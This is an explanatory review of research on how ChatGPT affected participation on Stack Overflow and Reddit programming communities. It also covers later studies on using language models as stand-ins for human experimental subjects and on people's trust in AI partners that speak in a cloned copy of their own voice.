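After OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, programmers could get answers in seconds instead of waiting for a volunteer on Stack Overflow. This could have drawn people away from the site, but volunteers could also have used ChatGPT to answer more questions. In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) followed Stack Overflow and Reddit's programming communities until March 2023. Stack Overflow lost visitors and questions, while the Reddit communities stayed about as busy as before.

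### A million fewer visits a day

To estimate ChatGPT's effect on visits to Stack Overflow, the researchers used synthetic control, a method that builds a stand-in for the affected site out of other sites. They had daily traffic figures for the 1,000 most popular websites from September 2022 onwards. They used a statistical technique to find a weighted mix of other sites that reproduced Stack Overflow's traffic before ChatGPT came out. In a made-up example, the best mix might be half the visits to a coding-tutorial site plus a fifth of the visits to an office-software site. If that mix tracks Stack Overflow closely until ChatGPT's release on November 30, its later values estimate what Stack Overflow's traffic would have been without ChatGPT.

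Actual traffic fell below the stand-in by about 1 million visits a day, or roughly 12% of the level just before the release. The researchers had only about three months of earlier data to match, and with so many sites to choose from, some mixes of sites will match that data by luck. Those months also didn't include Christmas, when programmers may stay away more than other people.

The second part of the study avoids the Christmas problem by using difference-in-differences, comparing daily question counts for Stack Overflow's 50 most popular topics with counts for the same topics in the same months a year earlier. If weekly questions on a topic fell by 50 in the first winter and by 150 in the second, the researchers would attribute the extra 100 to ChatGPT. In a column for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Burtch and his co-authors put the average fall at more than 10% per topic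 by late March 2023.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, object that comparing a community with itself a year earlier doesn't control for long-running trends. The objection is only partly right here, because a steady decline lowers the winter figure in both years and so cancels out. An accelerating decline would not cancel out, but Burtch and his co-authors found no significant difference between the two years in the weeks before ChatGPT's release.

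*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) found a similar fall using a different comparison. It compared Stack Overflow with two sites about mathematics, which ChatGPT was still weak at, and with Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had trouble accessing ChatGPT. Relative to these sites, posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% over six months, and were down about 25% by the end. Questions alone fell by about 10%, which is close to Burtch's figure, but this 10% estimate is less certain.

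The fall has since become much larger. In *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that new questions fell from 108,563 in November 2022 to 25,566 in December 2024. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that by November 2025, the number of questions across 30 programming languages was about 80% below the level projected from the earlier trend.

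It's hard to say how much of that is due to AI. The site was already shrinking, from about 110,000 posts a week in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. A site with fewer volunteers is also a worse place to ask questions, so an early loss can cause later ones. Researchers also no longer have a good comparison group. Del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors did not extend their main analysis past mid-2023, because capable models had reached Russia and China and had become better at mathematics.

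### Which questions disappeared?

The number of questions about Python, SQL and CSS fell a lot, while the number about Docker, SQL Server and the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft fell much less. Burtch and colleagues think this is because ChatGPT was trained on far more public material about the first group. Questions tended to fall more for technologies used in more projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Questions in the second group also often depend on a company's private systems, which ChatGPT couldn't access.

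This pattern has held up well. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found it across 69 topics, and Han and colleagues found it across their 30 languages. But popular languages also attract more beginners, so the cause could be easy questions rather than plentiful training data. Han and colleagues tried to separate the two using questions about Python. They concluded that the decline in easy questions was almost entirely in topics with plenty of data, but their estimates for the two groups of topics are similar. After ChatGPT's release, the weekly trend in the share of basic questions worsened by 0.13 percentage points in data-rich topics and 0.11 in data-scarce ones, though the second estimate is less precise.

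Burtch and his co-authors also found that the average question now came from an older account and contained more words of at least six letters. They took this to mean that newcomers with simple questions were leaving. Word length is a crude measure of difficulty, but better measures show the same trend. Han and colleagues checked a language model against human graders, then had it grade the difficulty of 54,600 Python questions. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total to 7% in three years, and advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%.

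The evidence on newcomers is mixed. Del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors sorted posts by how many times the author had posted before. Converted to percentages, their estimates look like this:

| Author's earlier posts | Change in number of posts |
|---|---|
| None | −8% |
| 1 to 10 | −22% |
| 11 to 100 | −22% |
| More than 100 | −15% |

First-time posters fell the least, which seems to contradict Burtch. Different measures may explain part of the conflict. Someone who opened an account in 2015 and asked a first question in 2023 has an old account but no earlier posts. The table also includes answers, while Burtch's account-age figures cover only questions. Still, the table gives little support to the idea that ChatGPT mainly drove away beginners.

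### Does social fabric protect a community?

Burtch and his co-authors found no clear decline in any of the Reddit programming communities they examined. They attribute this to "social fabric", meaning the bonds between members. On this view, people used Stack Overflow to get answers but used Reddit partly for the company, which ChatGPT couldn't replace as easily.

The study didn't measure those bonds. The researchers relied on earlier work that described Reddit as the more social site, and because they compared only two sites, any other difference between them could also explain the result. For example, almost every discussion on Stack Overflow starts with a specific technical question, while people in a Reddit programming community also share news, show off projects and complain about job interviews. ChatGPT doesn't replace those posts, even if the members are strangers to one another,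 and it may have given them something new to talk about. Because the researchers counted all posts together, questions could have fallen on Reddit too, offset by other posts.

If social bonds explain the difference, Reddit communities that mainly provide facts should have been more vulnerable. Ibrahim and Zaki studied 26 of these, including ones for legal advice, personal finance and tech support, and compared them with 90 hobby communities over the same months. Posts in the factual communities rose by an estimated 5.1%, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than 3.4%. They also used AI-detection software to check whether machine-written posts were hiding a loss of human ones. By 2024–25 the share of machine-written posts had risen only 2 to 3 percentage points more than in the hobby communities, probably too little to hide a large loss.

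So something about Reddit as a whole may have protected it, such as its huge audience or the variety of its posts. The social explanation could still be right if even Reddit's tax and legal forums are friendlier than Stack Overflow. A better test would compare more and less social communities on the same site. Ibrahim and Zaki considered comparing the factual communities with ones for grief and other personal troubles, but the two groups had grown at different rates for years before ChatGPT, so they couldn't interpret the difference.

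Burtch's finding about older accounts is also weak evidence for social fabric. People with old accounts may have more ties to the site, but they are probably also better programmers with harder questions. Pang and colleagues surveyed 217 people and interviewed 11 users of such communities, and concluded that sociability and reciprocity are essential to keeping the communities going. Their study shows what users value, but not whether those qualities kept anyone from leaving.

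### Did the answers get worse?

In the column, Burtch and his co-authors write that falling participation led to "a significant degradation in the quality of answers". Their evidence is that, after ChatGPT's release, an answer was more likely to have more downvotes than upvotes.

Votes can be a less reliable measure of an answer's quality when fewer people vote. If each voter has an 80% chance of upvoting an answer, it will get more downvotes than upvotes about 10% of the time with three voters, but the same answer will do so 20% of the time with only one.

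A drop in the number of voters probably isn't the main explanation, though. In slides about the study, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) note that the effect disappears entirely once they adjust for who wrote each answer. If a lack of voters were to blame, the same person's answers should also have done worse than before. The mix of people answering seems to have changed, which may have made the average answer worse, but there is no sign that individual volunteers were writing worse answers.

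Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no change in votes. They counted answers without votes as neutral, while Burtch and his co-authors left them out, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Later work supports the idea that the mix of volunteers changed. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) separates users who had mostly asked questions before ChatGPT from those who had mostly answered them. Afterwards, the habitual askers posted more answers on average, and these looked more like ChatGPT's. The share accepted by the person who asked the question fell by about 2 percentage points. The habitual answerers, who were the most experienced volunteers, wrote fewer answers, but their acceptance rate rose by about 2 points, so "degradation" is too simple a description.

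### What he thinks sites and companies should do

Because Burtch believes social fabric matters, he wants online communities to give members more reasons to interact. In his slides, he contrasts ChatGPT, which people use alone, with the image generator Midjourney, which people used in group chats where newcomers could watch and learn from others. He suggests that companies also design their AI tools for groups.

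He also wants AI tools to refer people to human experts. A company chatbot could answer an employee's question and name colleagues who know the subject. Those colleagues could then check the answer, and he suggests that employers reward them for doing so.

Reddit and Twitter had begun charging for automated access to their data, partly to get money from AI companies. In the column, Burtch and his co-authors ask whether Reddit should share some of that money with its users. They doubt that adding its own chatbot can save a public site, as Stack Overflow was planning to do, because users can easily switch to another chatbot. They think a chatbot could work better inside a company that bans outside tools.

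Neither the study nor the column tests any of these ideas. His earlier experiment with Reddit awards suggests that recognition gets people to post more, but it involved creative writing and took place before ChatGPT. The proposals about contact between users depend on the social-fabric explanation, which is still uncertain. Checking AI output and referring people to experts could be useful even if that explanation is wrong.

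Burtch and his co-authors wrote in the column that the quality of what language models could produce from public data "appears to be peaking", partly because AI-written text was contaminating the data. That claim is out of date, as models have improved enormously since then. Han and colleagues mention competitive programming and olympiad mathematics among the tasks AI has learned to do. The improvement also affects the forecast for Stack Overflow, since the specialized topics that seemed fairly safe in early 2023 have declined too. The column's point that AI companies have an interest in people continuing to write online doesn't depend on models having peaked.

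### Can a language model stand in for a person?

Some researchers and companies now use language models to stand in for survey respondents or experimental subjects, because that is cheaper than recruiting people. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with a simple game. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more.

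The safe choice is 20. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, which pays 39. A player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. The number a player asks for therefore roughly shows how many steps ahead they are thinking. In the original experiment with 108 people, the typical choice was 17, or three steps.

The researchers ran the game 1,000 times on each of eight models in early 2024: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet, and two versions each of Llama 3 and Llama 2. None reproduced the spread of human choices. Most of the advanced models chose 19 or 20, and some misunderstood the rules. Answers also changed when the researchers switched languages or told the model to act as a "rational" player.

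Earlier studies had found that models play a better-known game, the beauty contest, at least as well as people. Gao and colleagues suspected that the models had memorized it. When they asked the models to recite each game's instructions, the models did so correctly 75% to 100% of the time for the beauty contest but almost never for the shekel game. This is consistent with memorization, though a model could know a game's rules without knowing how people play it.

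The only approach that matched the human results was training GPT-4o further on the original players' choices and explanations. That is of little use to a researcher who wants to avoid collecting human data. Gao, Lee and colleagues published the final version in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2025.

Later work on the same game was more encouraging. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, gave copies of GPT-4o different instructions about how many steps ahead to think, then chose the mix of copies that best fit the original human answers. A good fit to those answers was therefore expected, but they then tested the same copies on 1,500 new games with 4,500 human players. On average, the copies assigned the players' actual choices about 1.5 times the probability that GPT-4o assigned without the instructions.

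This supports the warning against using a model without preparation, but also shows that a model can predict behavior in new situations if researchers prepare it with a good theory and some human data. Newer models still require care. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, a 2026 paper, reports that models play classic games differently from people, for example by sharing money more fairly, and that this difference has persisted across generations of models.

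### Trusting your own voice

Burtch has also studied what happens when an AI system sounds like the person using it. For *Digital Lyrebirds*, an article in *Management Science*, he and his co-authors ran experiments based on the investment game. In the usual version, a player decides how much money to give a partner, and giving more is a sign of trust. The sum then grows, and the partner decides how much to return.

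In these experiments, the partner was an AI system with a voice. The researchers examined how people's willingness to play with it depended on voice cloning and on whether they knew it was a chatbot. People trusted it significantly more when it spoke in a copy of their own voice. A company could use this to make a phone assistant more appealing, or a fraudster to win someone's confidence. We can't infer from this how well the more familiar scam works, in which the caller imitates a relative.
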